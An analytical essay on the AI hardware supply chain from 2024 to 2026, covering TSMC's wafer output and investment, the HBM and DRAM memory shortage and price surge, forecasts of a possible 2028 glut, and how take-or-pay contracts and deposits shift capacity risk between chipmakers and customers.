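Supply could have grown because fabs made more leading-edge wafers, AI companies took wafers from other customers, or chip designers got more computing power from each wafer. Nvidia's figures for the first nine months of 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

Nvidia sold 25% more chips in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and their total computing power was 2.9 times as high. Part of the gain in computing power per chip came from putting more silicon in each chip. B200s and B300s, which made up 63% of the chips Nvidia sold in 2025, each contain two large pieces of silicon, called dies, while the H100 has one die of about the same size. The number of dies Nvidia sold doubled, and computing power per die rose by only about 40%.

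Part of that 40% rise came from Nvidia selling fewer H20s in 2025, not from better technology. The H20 is a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China. It uses a full-sized die but counts as only 0.15 of an H100, and it made up nearly a quarter of the chips Nvidia sold in those months of 2024, which lowered that year's average. If H20s are left out of both years, computing power per die rose by about 23%.

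The doubling in dies came from both higher total wafer output and a larger share for Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly wafer output at the 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer nodes add up to about 2.5 million wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of just over 50%.

| Source of growth in Nvidia's computing power, 2024 to 2025 | Multiplied supply by |
|---|---|
| More leading-edge wafers for all customers | 1.5 |
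| A larger share of those wafers for Nvidia | 1.3 |
| More computing power from the same area of silicon | 1.4 |
| All three together | 2.9 |

The wafer estimates are the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an assumed price that stays the same every quarter, so if TSMC raised its prices, some of the apparent growth in wafers is inflation. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that shipments of 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 were 4 to 12% lower than Epoch's figure. The figures also measure output rather than capacity, so part of the increase may have come from fuller use of existing production lines. The second row also includes the effects of several other factors, including improvements in yield and chips that Nvidia had made but not yet sold.

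Leading-edge output grew quickly in 2025, even with a generous allowance for these errors. The timing fits the investment boom of 2021 and 2022, since a fab begun then would have been increasing production in 2024 and 2025. AI companies therefore benefited from plants that TSMC had started for phones, computers and 5G equipment before ChatGPT was released.

Epoch has no wafer data from before 2024, but chip figures partly explain that year's growth. The total computing power of the chips Nvidia sold tripled from 2023 to 2024, as did the number of dies, while computing power per die hardly changed. The growth therefore came from more silicon and more packaging.

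### How many wafers are left to take?

AI chips still use a small share of the world's leading-edge wafers. Epoch AI estimates that chips from the four large American designers used about 11% across 2024 and 2025. Its earlier estimate for 2025 alone was 12% of the wafers, compared with over 90% of the supply of CoWoS and of HBM.

The share probably rose. The four designers' spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that logic dies stayed at 13 to 14% of the total. Their spending on logic therefore grew by a factor of about 2.4, while wafer supply grew by a factor of 1.5. If the share averaged 11% over the two years, it would have risen from about 8% to about 13%.

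AI companies can easily afford to outbid other buyers for wafers. The four designers spent around $7 billion on logic dies in 2025, while Nvidia took in $111 billion from its data-center processors in nine months of that year. If wafer prices had doubled, the four would have paid about $7 billion more, which Nvidia could have covered by itself. A phone maker earns far less revenue per wafer, so the same increase would take up a much larger share of it.

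AI could run short of wafers within a few years, even though it used only 12% of them in 2025. Suppose its use doubles every year, as Nvidia's did in 2025, while total output grows by 30% a year, roughly the rate between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. AI's share would then be 18% in 2026, 28% in 2027, 44% in 2028 and 67% in 2029, and in 2030 AI would need more wafers than the whole industry makes. Its use would have to grow more slowly before then, because data centers also need networking chips and ordinary processors from the same fabs.

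The limit will come sooner at the newest nodes. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves from the 5-nanometer family to 3 nanometers. AI designers used about 460,000 wafers in 2025, a 12% share. The world made about 1.4 million 3-nanometer wafers that year, so moving all AI production to that node at once would have taken a third of them. TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometer tools to 3 nanometers, which will ease the constraint, but Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

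### Did TSMC build too little?

TSMC's capital spending fell while accelerators were scarce. It jumped in 2021, during the pandemic shortage, then stayed roughly flat, with declines in both 2023 and 2024, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, which implies about $30 billion in 2024. TSMC planned to spend $52 to $56 billion in 2026. By April it was heading for the upper end of that range, according to Ray Data Co's *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026), a summary of a later piece by Thompson.

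Thompson argues that TSMC has held back AI. He says the company did not believe in the boom when its customers did, and that its low investment earlier in the decade caused the 2026 shortage. He quotes executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all reported more demand for AI computing than they could supply. Some of the best evidence comes from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who told analysts in January 2026 that cloud companies had planned their power supplies five or six years ahead and now considered TSMC's chips the bottleneck.

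Wei replied that new spending takes years to increase supply. He said the 2026 budget would add almost nothing that year and only a little in 2027, because TSMC was mainly investing for 2028 and 2029. He admitted to being "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, and said careless investment would be a "big disaster" for the company. He had spent three or four months questioning customers, and their customers, about their demand. Inflated orders have misled TSMC before, so he had reason to be cautious.

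More logic fabs would have produced few extra AI accelerators in any year from 2023 to 2025. Packaging was scarce in 2023 and 2024, and TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 while its total capital spending fell. In 2025 the main bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which TSMC does not make.

Thompson's case is stronger for 2026. If TSMC had decided in early 2023 to build a fab in Taiwan, the fab would have delivered its first chips around the middle of 2025 and reached full output in 2026 or 2027, when leading-edge wafers were becoming scarce. But TSMC would have had to make that decision while the rest of its market was shrinking, and to foresee that Nvidia's revenue from data-center processors would grow about ninefold in two years. Few people foresaw that. Even specialists who followed CoWoS in 2023 expected half or less of the capacity that TSMC built by the end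 of 2024.

Thompson also points out that the large cloud companies' capex has grown much faster than TSMC's. TSMC's capex doesn't have to keep pace every year, though. Cloud companies must raise their spending to buy more chips each year, unless prices fall, but a chipmaker can keep adding capacity with flat spending as long as it spends more than it needs to maintain its old fabs. This is how TSMC's wafer output could grow by half in 2025 after two years of falling investment. Still, if cloud companies want chip purchases to grow at the same pace for many years, TSMC's investment will eventually have to grow as fast.

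Thompson does not think TSMC is being foolish, since a foundry must pay most of its costs even when its capacity sits idle. But he objects that TSMC avoids this risk by leaving cloud companies with the risk of losing revenue when they cannot get chips.

TSMC can be right to hold back on building a new fab even when its customers are right to complain. Suppose the fab would earn TSMC $5 billion if AI demand holds up and lose it $10 billion if demand does not. If demand holds up, TSMC's customers would gain another $30 billion from the extra chips. TSMC should build only if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 67%, but for TSMC and its customers together, building is worthwhile at any chance above 22%. If the true chance is 50%, building would lose TSMC $2.5 billion on average, while TSMC and its customers together would gain $12.5 billion.

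Thompson proposes more competition as the remedy. If TSMC feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, it would invest more to keep them, and the rival's fabs would also add to supply. But a chip designer needs years to get a product working on another company's process and may end up with a worse chip. Designers have therefore mostly stayed with TSMC, and its rivals have had little reason to build fabs for them. A rival that started a fab in 2026 would also face the delays that Wei described, so its chips would arrive in about 2028 or 2029, when TSMC's own new capacity is also due.

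TSMC became more confident during 2026. In April it raised its forecast for that year's revenue growth to more than 30%, and Wei said that AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, were causing another jump in computing needs. Ray Data Co describes this as a shift from scepticism to belief. TSMC's spending plans changed less than its outlook. Even $56 billion would be only 37% more than it spent in 2025, the same percentage increase as in 2025.

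## Why did memory chips run short in 2025 and 2026?

By late 2025 the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had spread to ordinary DRAM, including the memory in laptops and phones. Memory makers had cut investment after the losses of 2023, so they had little new capacity when AI companies began buying more. They were also converting more of their existing lines to HBM, which needs far more wafers per bit than ordinary DRAM.

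### How AI took supply from everyone else

KB Securities estimates that HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), takes roughly three times the wafer capacity of ordinary DRAM (Kim, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). Linda Sui, an industry analyst, told The Korea Herald that SK hynix used over 20% of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2025 and that Samsung used a similar share. Both shares were still rising in 2026.

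Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers and uses 20 of them for HBM. If each wafer yields either one unit of ordinary DRAM or about a third of a unit of HBM, the industry makes 80 units of ordinary DRAM and about 7 of HBM. Moving another 10 wafers to HBM adds about 3 units of HBM and removes 10 of ordinary DRAM. New capacity may not make up the loss. If the industry expands from 100 to 105 wafers while HBM's share rises from 20% to 25%, about 79 wafers are left for ordinary DRAM instead of 80, so its output grows only if the chips get denser.

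AI companies also began buying more ordinary DRAM. Cloud companies expanded their general-purpose servers as AI companies moved from training models to running them for customers, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Memory makers had not planned for this. Micron raised its forecast for 2025 growth in server shipments from mid-single digits to about 10% in its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025).

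At first, HBM was more lucrative than ordinary DRAM. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) puts the mid-2025 price of HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, at more than four times that of DDR5, the standard memory for new PCs and servers. If HBM3e also needed three times as many wafers for the same amount of memory, each wafer brought in at least a third more revenue. But DDR5 prices had to rise by only about a third to close that gap, and ordinary DRAM prices rose by more than that in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

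HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled. Counterpoint Research, whose figures appear in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, attributes the falling share to AI agents, which rely heavily on ordinary servers with standard memory. HBM production's use of wafers is therefore a better explanation for the start of the shortage than for its worsening in 2026.

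### How far prices rose

TrendForce tracks the contract prices of conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) and repeatedly underestimated how fast they would rise. The table shows the change from one quarter to the next, using the two Evertiq reports above, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) and *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

| Quarter | Earlier forecast | Later figure |
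|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 8–13%, raised to 18–23% in late October | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 55–60% in early January | 90–95%, still a forecast in late February |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | – |

The later figures for the first two quarters imply that prices nearly tripled in six months. Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* gives the contract price of one DDR5 chip as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. The price therefore rose to 5.5 times its earlier level, an increase of about 450%, though Tom's Hardware reports more than 550%. The article also gives the chip's capacity as 16 gigabytes, while TechRadar gives 16 gigabits, an eighth as much. TechRadar must be right, because a 16-gigabit chip at $48 costs $3 per gigabit, which is plausible given the average of $1.90 for all DRAM. A 16-gigabyte chip at that price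 would cost less than 40 cents per gigabit.

Part of the price increase was a recovery from the slump. Libnanews' *AMR Price* (2026) collects the yearly changes in Micron's average DRAM prices from the company's annual reports. Prices fell by almost half in fiscal 2023, then rose by just over 10% in fiscal 2024, a little over 40% in fiscal 2025 and about 180% in fiscal 2026. They were still below their fiscal 2022 level in fiscal 2025, but somewhat more than twice that level in fiscal 2026. The averages also reflect changes in what Micron sells, such as more HBM.

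Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while bits shipped rose only about 4% in the quarter. With so little extra supply, AI companies got more memory largely because other buyers got less. Smartphone shipments fell 20% from a year earlier, and PC shipments fell from 78.5 million to 62.7 million.

Price rises slowed late in the year. HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환*, a summary of a Korean newspaper article, reports that the price of a common PC chip, the 8-gigabit DDR4, rose 1.8% in November to $28, after monthly increases of 4 to 25%. The price of a standard NAND chip fell 8%, its first drop in 23 months, but customers are replacing this older type with other products. Slower increases don't necessarily mean that supply has caught up, because TrendForce estimates that long-term contracts cap the price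 of nearly half the memory being bought, as MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reports.

### How quickly makers invested

Micron's capital budget closely followed memory prices. In autumn 2025, the company planned capital expenditure of $18 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. By March 2026, it planned to spend over $25 billion that year and to increase spending by more than $10 billion in 2027, as Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported. Micron spent $27.4 billion in fiscal 2026. It then planned to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*.

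The company raised its budget within months, but the extra output will take years. Most of the latest increase is for construction, chiefly to provide cleanroom space from late 2028. Its rivals are investing too, and Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, warns that the danger of a glut may come only when the new plants open.

In March 2026 Clark Tseng of SEMI estimated that world DRAM capacity would grow about 4.8% a year through 2030, and contrasted this with growth of roughly 38% a year in AI infrastructure spending by the four largest cloud companies. The comparison exaggerates the gap because capacity is measured in wafers and spending in dollars, so higher memory prices raise spending even if the companies get no more memory. If density also improves by 7% a year, as it has over the past decade, 4.8% more wafers yield about 12% more bits, not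 counting the bits lost as HBM takes a larger share of wafers.

SEMI's estimate that DRAM capacity will grow 4.8% a year also looks low compared with the makers' plans. Samsung can process about 660,000 DRAM wafers a month and had 36% of DRAM revenue in late 2025. If its share of capacity is similar, the world total is about 1.8 million wafers a month, and growth at SEMI's rate would add about 480,000 between 2025 and 2030. New Samsung lines at Pyeongtaek and the expansion plans of CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would together add about 420,000. That leaves only 60,000 for all other projects, so either SEMI's estimate is out of date or it allows for cancelled plans and the closure of old lines.

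The table lists the main projects, with dates from TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ HBM Focus Could Limit DRAM Growth Through 2026* (2025) and *Memory Giants’ HBM Cleanroom Race* (2026), TechRadar, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

| Fab | Planned date |
|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju (mainly HBM) | Cleanrooms ready in February and March 2026 |
| Samsung P4, Pyeongtaek, second phase | 60,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 |
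| SK hynix, first Yongin fab | Opens in May 2027 |
| Micron, Boise, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Substantial output in the second half of 2027 |
| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | 25,000 more wafers a month from late 2027 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Production from late 2027 |
| CXMT, Shanghai | Volume production in 2027 |

Samsung had halted construction of P5 during the downturn and planned to resume in October 2025. That month, a Taiwanese newspaper reported that production would begin in late 2027. In February 2026, a Korean newspaper reported that Samsung had moved the start of production from early 2028 to late 2027, which was the date already reported in October. Samsung was reportedly using night shifts and building the structure at the same time as the gas and chemical systems. Even so, P5 would take about two years from the restart to production, slightly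 longer than the average new Korean fab in VerWey's data. It is unusually large, with about as much floor area as Samsung's two previous fabs there combined.

Micron agreed to pay $1.8 billion for PSMC's Tongluo site and its cleanroom, without the production equipment, according to TrendForce's *Micron’s Acquisition of PSMC’s Tongluo Fab Could Lift Global DRAM Supply Outlook* (2026). Buying an existing cleanroom saves the time needed to build one. The first phase should add more than 10% to Micron's end-of-2026 capacity in the second half of 2027.

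The same Korean newspaper estimated that buying the fab saved Micron over a year. That is right if a new memory fab takes about three years, as The Korea Herald reports. But Tongluo should deliver 18 to 23 months after the deal became public, which saves only 4 to 9 months if a new fab in Taiwan takes 27 months, as estimated earlier.

### What makers could not do, and what they chose not to do

Memory makers could do little to raise output quickly in 2026. An industry official told The Korea Herald that Samsung and SK hynix were running every available factory at full capacity. Micron blamed construction times, permits, a lack of skilled workers and smaller gains from each new process, according to the summary in moomoo's *Micron Q3 FY2026 earnings conference call*.

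Memory makers did not lack money. Micron's operations brought in $44 billion in its last fiscal quarter, about four times its capital expenditure. The company plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, starting in December 2026 (鲍, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*). But even if it spent that cash on new fabs instead, most of the extra chips would arrive in 2028 or later.

In 2023 and 2024, memory makers could still have started fabs that would open in 2026, but few people then expected AI to need so much ordinary memory.

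They also chose how much capacity to add during the shortage. Sui thinks the main cause was a real lack of capacity, but that "a rational profit strategy also plays a role". She told The Korea Herald in March 2026 that expanding by 15 to 20% might not bring prices down immediately but could cause a glut in 2028. A company that expected a glut had reason to build less than its customers wanted, even without consulting its rivals.

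Some makers also seem to have held back chips they had made or could make. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) reports that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. The sources probably meant that supply to smaller buyers would shrink as makers reserved more chips for cloud companies. It would be very unusual for companies with full fabs and gross margins above 80% to cut their total output that much.

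A class action in the United States accuses Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of working together to fix prices and reduce supply, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027*. The plaintiffs allege that the three companies cut production at the same time, coordinated a move to HBM and abandoned older kinds of DRAM. No court finding supports these claims so far. Samsung and SK hynix declined to comment on their production plans when The Korea Herald asked in March. Micron publicly attributes the shortage to the physical limits listed above.

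The plaintiffs argue that the makers moved to HBM even though it was less profitable per chip. That doesn't fit mid-2025, when HBM3e sold for more than four times the price of DDR5 and each company had its own reason to switch. The argument is stronger for 2026, after ordinary DRAM had become more profitable. But HBM customers reserve supply well ahead, so a maker might not have been able to switch back immediately. Three companies can also make the same move without an agreement, because they see the same prices. To prove collusion, the plaintiffs would need evidence of communication, or of decisions that made sense for one company only if the others did the same.

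### A shortage or a glut in 2028?

Micron expects the market to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. It told investors that it could not see when supply and demand would balance, even with the cleanrooms the industry plans to build. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, doubts that supply will exceed demand even by 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Musk warned of a chip glut from China in 2028*.

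Others expect prices to start falling much sooner. Kyung Kye-hyun, a former head of Samsung's chip division, predicts that Chinese expansion will sharply increase supply in the second half of 2027 and that prices will be falling by early 2028 (洪, *中企大幅擴產》三星前總裁、希捷高層示警 記憶體族群股價重挫*). Elon Musk expects large volumes of Chinese memory from 2028. Jim Handy, an American memory analyst, is more worried about demand. He told Lee (2026), in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*, that cloud companies would eventually slow their spending and that memory prices would then collapse.

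| Forecast | Assumption about AI spending | Assumption about Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, SK hynix: shortage to 2028 or 2030 | Keeps growing strongly | Their added capacity is not enough |
| Huang: no glut by 2029 | The AI boom persists | Same |
| Sui: balance by late 2027, possible glut in 2028 | Growth returns to normal | Not central, since the large makers' own expansion could cause the glut |
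| Kyung: falling prices by early 2028 | May shrink after 2028 if returns disappoint | Rapid expansion from late 2027 |
| Musk: glut after 2028 | Not stated | Large volumes from 2028 |
| Handy: collapse at an uncertain date | Slows because revenue doesn't keep up | Not central |

Most of these people have an interest in the answer. Micron and SK hynix can charge more if buyers fear running out, Huang sells chips that need the memory, and Musk's companies buy it. Kyung still advises Samsung, so his warning is more striking than a customer's would be.

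Optimistic forecasts depend on cloud companies spending an enormous amount on memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that these companies' capital expenditure will rise 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% to 68%. On those figures, spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while spending on everything else, including accelerators and buildings, would fall by about 9%, which would be odd while companies are expanding their data centers. KB Securities expects memory's share to rise only from 40% to 57%, which leaves room for other spending to grow by about 15%.

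Handy says companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI already spend roughly 40% of their revenue on capital expenditure. Even if they only stopped increasing that spending as the fabs due in 2027 and 2028 opened, there would be a glut, and memory makers would have to lower prices to sell the extra output.

He also thinks gross margins could fall from above 80% to near zero within about two quarters, and prices could return to their 2024 level. The two claims are consistent, since the price of the 16-gigabit chip would have to fall 82% just to return to its October 2025 level. Such a fall would be steeper than the 67% drop over eight months in 1985. His forecast is therefore possible but extreme, and long-term contracts may slow the decline.

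TrendForce's recent price forecasts fall between these views. In November 2026 it predicted that prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Those increases would still add up to 8–31% over the year. But TrendForce also became more pessimistic about demand in 2027 and 2028, citing cloud companies' cash flow, shortages of other parts and the risk that lenders will cut funding to smaller AI cloud providers.

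Investors seem to expect a bust. Shares in Samsung and SK hynix fell by about a third in the three months to late November. KB Securities, which thinks the shares are undervalued, said they were trading at around three times the next year's projected earnings. Few shareholders would sell at that price if they believed record profits would last until 2030.

Much of the disagreement about supply concerns CXMT. It has three fabs that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned fabs could raise its total above 600,000. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) gives a much higher figure in its headline, but three fabs of that size cannot process 720,000 wafers a month, so the figure is more plausible as a projection. CXMT also says its newest process yields at least 50% more chips per wafer than the previous one. If it processed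 twice as many wafers and used the new process for all of them, it would make three times as much memory. Since CXMT has about 10% of the market, this would add roughly 20% to today's world supply.

CXMT may not manage this soon. Shilov (2026), in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, identifies access to advanced chipmaking tools as the bottleneck. American restrictions prevent CXMT from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Roh Geun-chang, a Korean analyst, told Korea JoongAng Daily that TSMC and the three large memory makers were also buying up the other equipment CXMT needs. CXMT is turning to Chinese toolmakers, which will receive much of a planned $5.2 billion investment, according to IBTimes Australia's *CXMT Shares Slip 1.4% as China's DRAM Champion Eyes $5.2 Billion Expansion*. CXMT raised $8.6 billion when it listed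 its shares in July 2026, so it can pay for more.

CXMT does not yet make HBM in volume, so its new fabs would first add to the supply of ordinary DRAM. That could still ease the HBM shortage, because lower DDR5 prices would give Samsung, SK hynix and Micron a reason to move more wafers back to HBM. AI companies might then get more of the memory they need even while PC memory was oversupplied.

The size of any glut will also depend on how many of their new buildings memory makers equip. Micron expects its construction spending to grow much faster than its equipment spending in fiscal 2027, so it can still leave some cleanrooms empty if demand weakens.

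## Can customers get chipmakers to build sooner?

Chipmakers build less than their customers would like, as TSMC did in the years before 2026, because they would bear the loss if demand faded. Customers can get them to build more by agreeing to bear part of that loss. In 2026 customers signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though only some of these pay for new capacity.

### How a deposit changes the decision

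In the earlier TSMC example, if demand held up, the chipmaker would earn $5 billion from a fab and its customers would gain another $30 billion. The chipmaker would lose $10 billion if demand faded. If the two outcomes were equally likely, it wouldn't build the fab.

Now suppose the customers offer a deposit of $6 billion. It counts towards their purchases if demand holds up, and the chipmaker keeps it if they don't buy. The chipmaker's loss if demand is weak shrinks to $4 billion, so it gains $0.5 billion on average by building. The customers have an even chance of gaining $30 billion or losing $6 billion, for an average gain of $12 billion. With the deposit, the chipmaker breaks even on average if the chance of strong demand is 44%, down from 67%.

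The deposit works only if the chipmaker can keep it. If the chipmaker had to repay the $6 billion whatever happened, the deposit would be a loan, and the chipmaker would still lose $10 billion in the bad case. A loan helps a company that can't raise the money elsewhere.

A deposit also adds no capacity if the chipmaker would have built anyway. At a 70% chance of strong demand, the fab is already worth building, and the deposit only affects who gets the chips.

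### Other ways to share the risk

A long-term agreement may commit the customer to very little. According to iNews24's *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (2026), Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the memory industry's old long-term agreements were 12-month handshakes that did not oblige anyone to buy. Even a binding 12-month contract would expire before a new fab had any chips to sell.

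Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer must buy an agreed volume or pay anyway. McKinsey's *Strategies to lead in the semiconductor world*, written during the pandemic shortage, recommended such contracts to match capacity more closely to demand. The contracts also discourage double ordering, since a customer that orders twice what it needs has to pay for all of it. McKinsey suggested that chipmakers might instead require binding forecasts more than 18 months ahead. Eighteen months is long enough to equip many empty cleanrooms, but building a new fab in Taiwan takes about nine months longer.

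Customers can also buy the tools and install them in the chipmaker's building. Tools make up at least 60% of the cost of a fab, so this moves most of the risk to the customer.

An equity stake by itself doesn't make a fab's other owners more willing to build, because the customer shares the profit as well as the loss. A customer that owns a fifth of the fab in the example bears $2 billion of the loss and takes $1 billion of the profit. The other owners stand to gain $4 billion or lose $8 billion, so they still want a 67% chance of strong demand before they build. The stake makes a difference if the customer overpays for its shares or can influence the decision.

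A customer that builds its own fab removes the conflict, because it receives both the $30 billion and the fab's profit or loss. It should build at any chance above 22%. But it needs a manufacturing process, and it must keep the fab at least 80% full, which is harder with one company's products than with many. Elon Musk's Terafab is the best-known plan of this kind. Based on estimates from TSMC's C.C. Wei, a fab begun at the end of 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031, or later if its owner also had to develop the process.

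### What the contracts of 2021 and 2022 did

GlobalFoundries, a foundry that makes mostly mature chips, tied its expansion to long-term agreements with customers. When it announced one with the chip designer Qualcomm in August 2022, it said it was signing a series of them and expanding worldwide with government help (Qualcomm, 2022). It also said demand was growing at an unprecedented rate, although demand for phones and computers had begun to fall about two months earlier.

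GlobalFoundries kept collecting prepayments as its customers became more cautious. In an earnings call published by Insider Monkey, an analyst asked why prepayments had risen by about 34% in a quarter when the company was wary about demand. He asked whether customers were paying up front in return for more time to take their chips. Tom Caulfield, then chief executive, answered that most of the business was single-source, meaning the customer has no other supplier for that chip. Such customers have good reason to honour their contracts even in a slump.

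Foundries' combined revenue fell in early 2023 despite the contracts. But that revenue came from both contracted and ordinary sales, so the fall doesn't show how often foundries enforced the terms, renegotiated them or waived them.

Memory makers had even less protection, because their agreements were not binding and customers could easily switch to another maker's chips. CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*, a Reuters report, gives this as the reason earlier long-term deals failed to smooth the cycle. Micron lost $5.3 billion in 2023.

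### What memory buyers signed in 2026

Micron's new contracts are much stricter. By June 2026 it had signed 16 take-or-pay agreements, with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones in the car industry. Most run from 2026 to the end of 2030, while those with car suppliers generally last three years. According to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*, the 16 agreements covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND over the period. The company expects such contracts to eventually bring in at least half of its revenue.

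The 16 contracts guarantee Micron at least $100 billion in revenue, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers have backed this with about $18 billion in cash and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. Fortune (2026) reports that customers who back out lose this money. The remaining $78 billion depends on customers honoring the contracts or Micron enforcing them. Prices can move each quarter between a floor and a ceiling, and Mehrotra says that even at the floor, Micron's gross margin would be well above any previous peak.

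It is harder to tell whether the contracts made Micron build more. Micron can spend the deposits on anything. In the quarter when it announced the contracts, it forecast capex of about $27 billion, slightly less than analysts expected. It has since raised its spending sharply, but record prices gave it reason to do that anyway. The guaranteed revenue averages $20 billion a year, less than half of what Micron plans to invest in fiscal 2027. The company is still relying mostly on sales that nobody has guaranteed, although it has signed more contracts since June.

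The contracts do give customers priority in a shortage. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, warned that buyers who don't sign "may not be able to get much allocation" in the next one, according to International Business Times Australia's *Micron Warns Customers Who Skip Long-Term Chip Contracts Risk Losing Future Memory*. After the 2021 shortage, car suppliers have been willing to sign, and Micron lists Denso, Hyundai Mobis and Visteon among those that have.

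Samsung and SK hynix are also signing long-term agreements. The largest announced sum, more than $500 billion, is the least firm. It is for a partnership that Nvidia and SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, announced in July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The partnership includes a long-term supply of AI memory, but the total also covers data centers, and the companies had signed only letters of intent.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

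Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Most of the latest increase was for memory over several years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Higher memory prices probably account for some of the growth, since Nvidia now has to commit more money for the same number of chips.

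The payment dates suggest most of this money reserves output from plants that already exist or are under construction. Nvidia expects to take $364 billion worth, or 93%, by January 2029. A company that decided in November 2026 to build a fab in Taiwan would sell the fab's first chips in about February 2029. Some of the commitments may still have persuaded suppliers to put tools in empty cleanrooms, or to keep going with fabs they might otherwise have delayed.

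Even promises on this scale could not secure enough chips quickly. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but that it could get enough supply for only about 70% growth. By November it had added $111 billion in commitments and raised its growth forecast to 75%.

Other Nvidia contracts do pay for expansion, mostly in packaging and in substrates, the small circuit boards that packaged chips sit on. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) gives the dates. The table compares these deals with those that mainly secure supply.

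| Agreement | What the buyer provides | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Micron's 16 contracts | $18 billion in cash, $4 billion in letters of credit and a duty to buy | Reserves supply, and may encourage Micron to build |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | Promises to buy $390 billion worth | Mostly reserves supply due by January 2029 |
| Nvidia and SK hynix | Letters of intent | No firm volume announced |
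| Nvidia and Amkor (packaging) | Nearly $3 billion, including prepayments | Expands plants in Arizona and South Korea |
| Nvidia and SPIL (packaging) | Several billion dollars in funding | Adds lines for Nvidia by mid-2029 |
| Nvidia and Kinsus (substrates) | A supply agreement | More than triples capacity for Nvidia by the third quarter of 2028 |

Even with Nvidia's funding, SPIL's expansion will take more than two and a half years from the November announcement. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity much faster in 2024 because it had buildings ready for the tools.

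### Can the buyers pay in a downturn?

Take-or-pay contracts matter most when customers no longer want the chips, and by then the customers may be short of money. Suppose the customers in the first example promise to pay $6 billion if demand fades, instead of paying it in advance. If the chipmaker expects to collect only half, its expected loss when demand fades is $7 billion, and building the plant once again loses money on average.

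Nvidia looks fairly likely to keep its own promises to buy. Its forecasts imply revenue of roughly $740 billion in fiscal 2028 and a gross margin of 72 to 73%, so its products would cost about $200 billion to make. It has committed to $203 billion of purchases that year, which leaves it little room to cut orders. But its margins are so high that it could pay for those purchases and its current operating expenses even if revenue were about two-thirds below forecast. This rough estimate ignores what it owes suppliers in later years.

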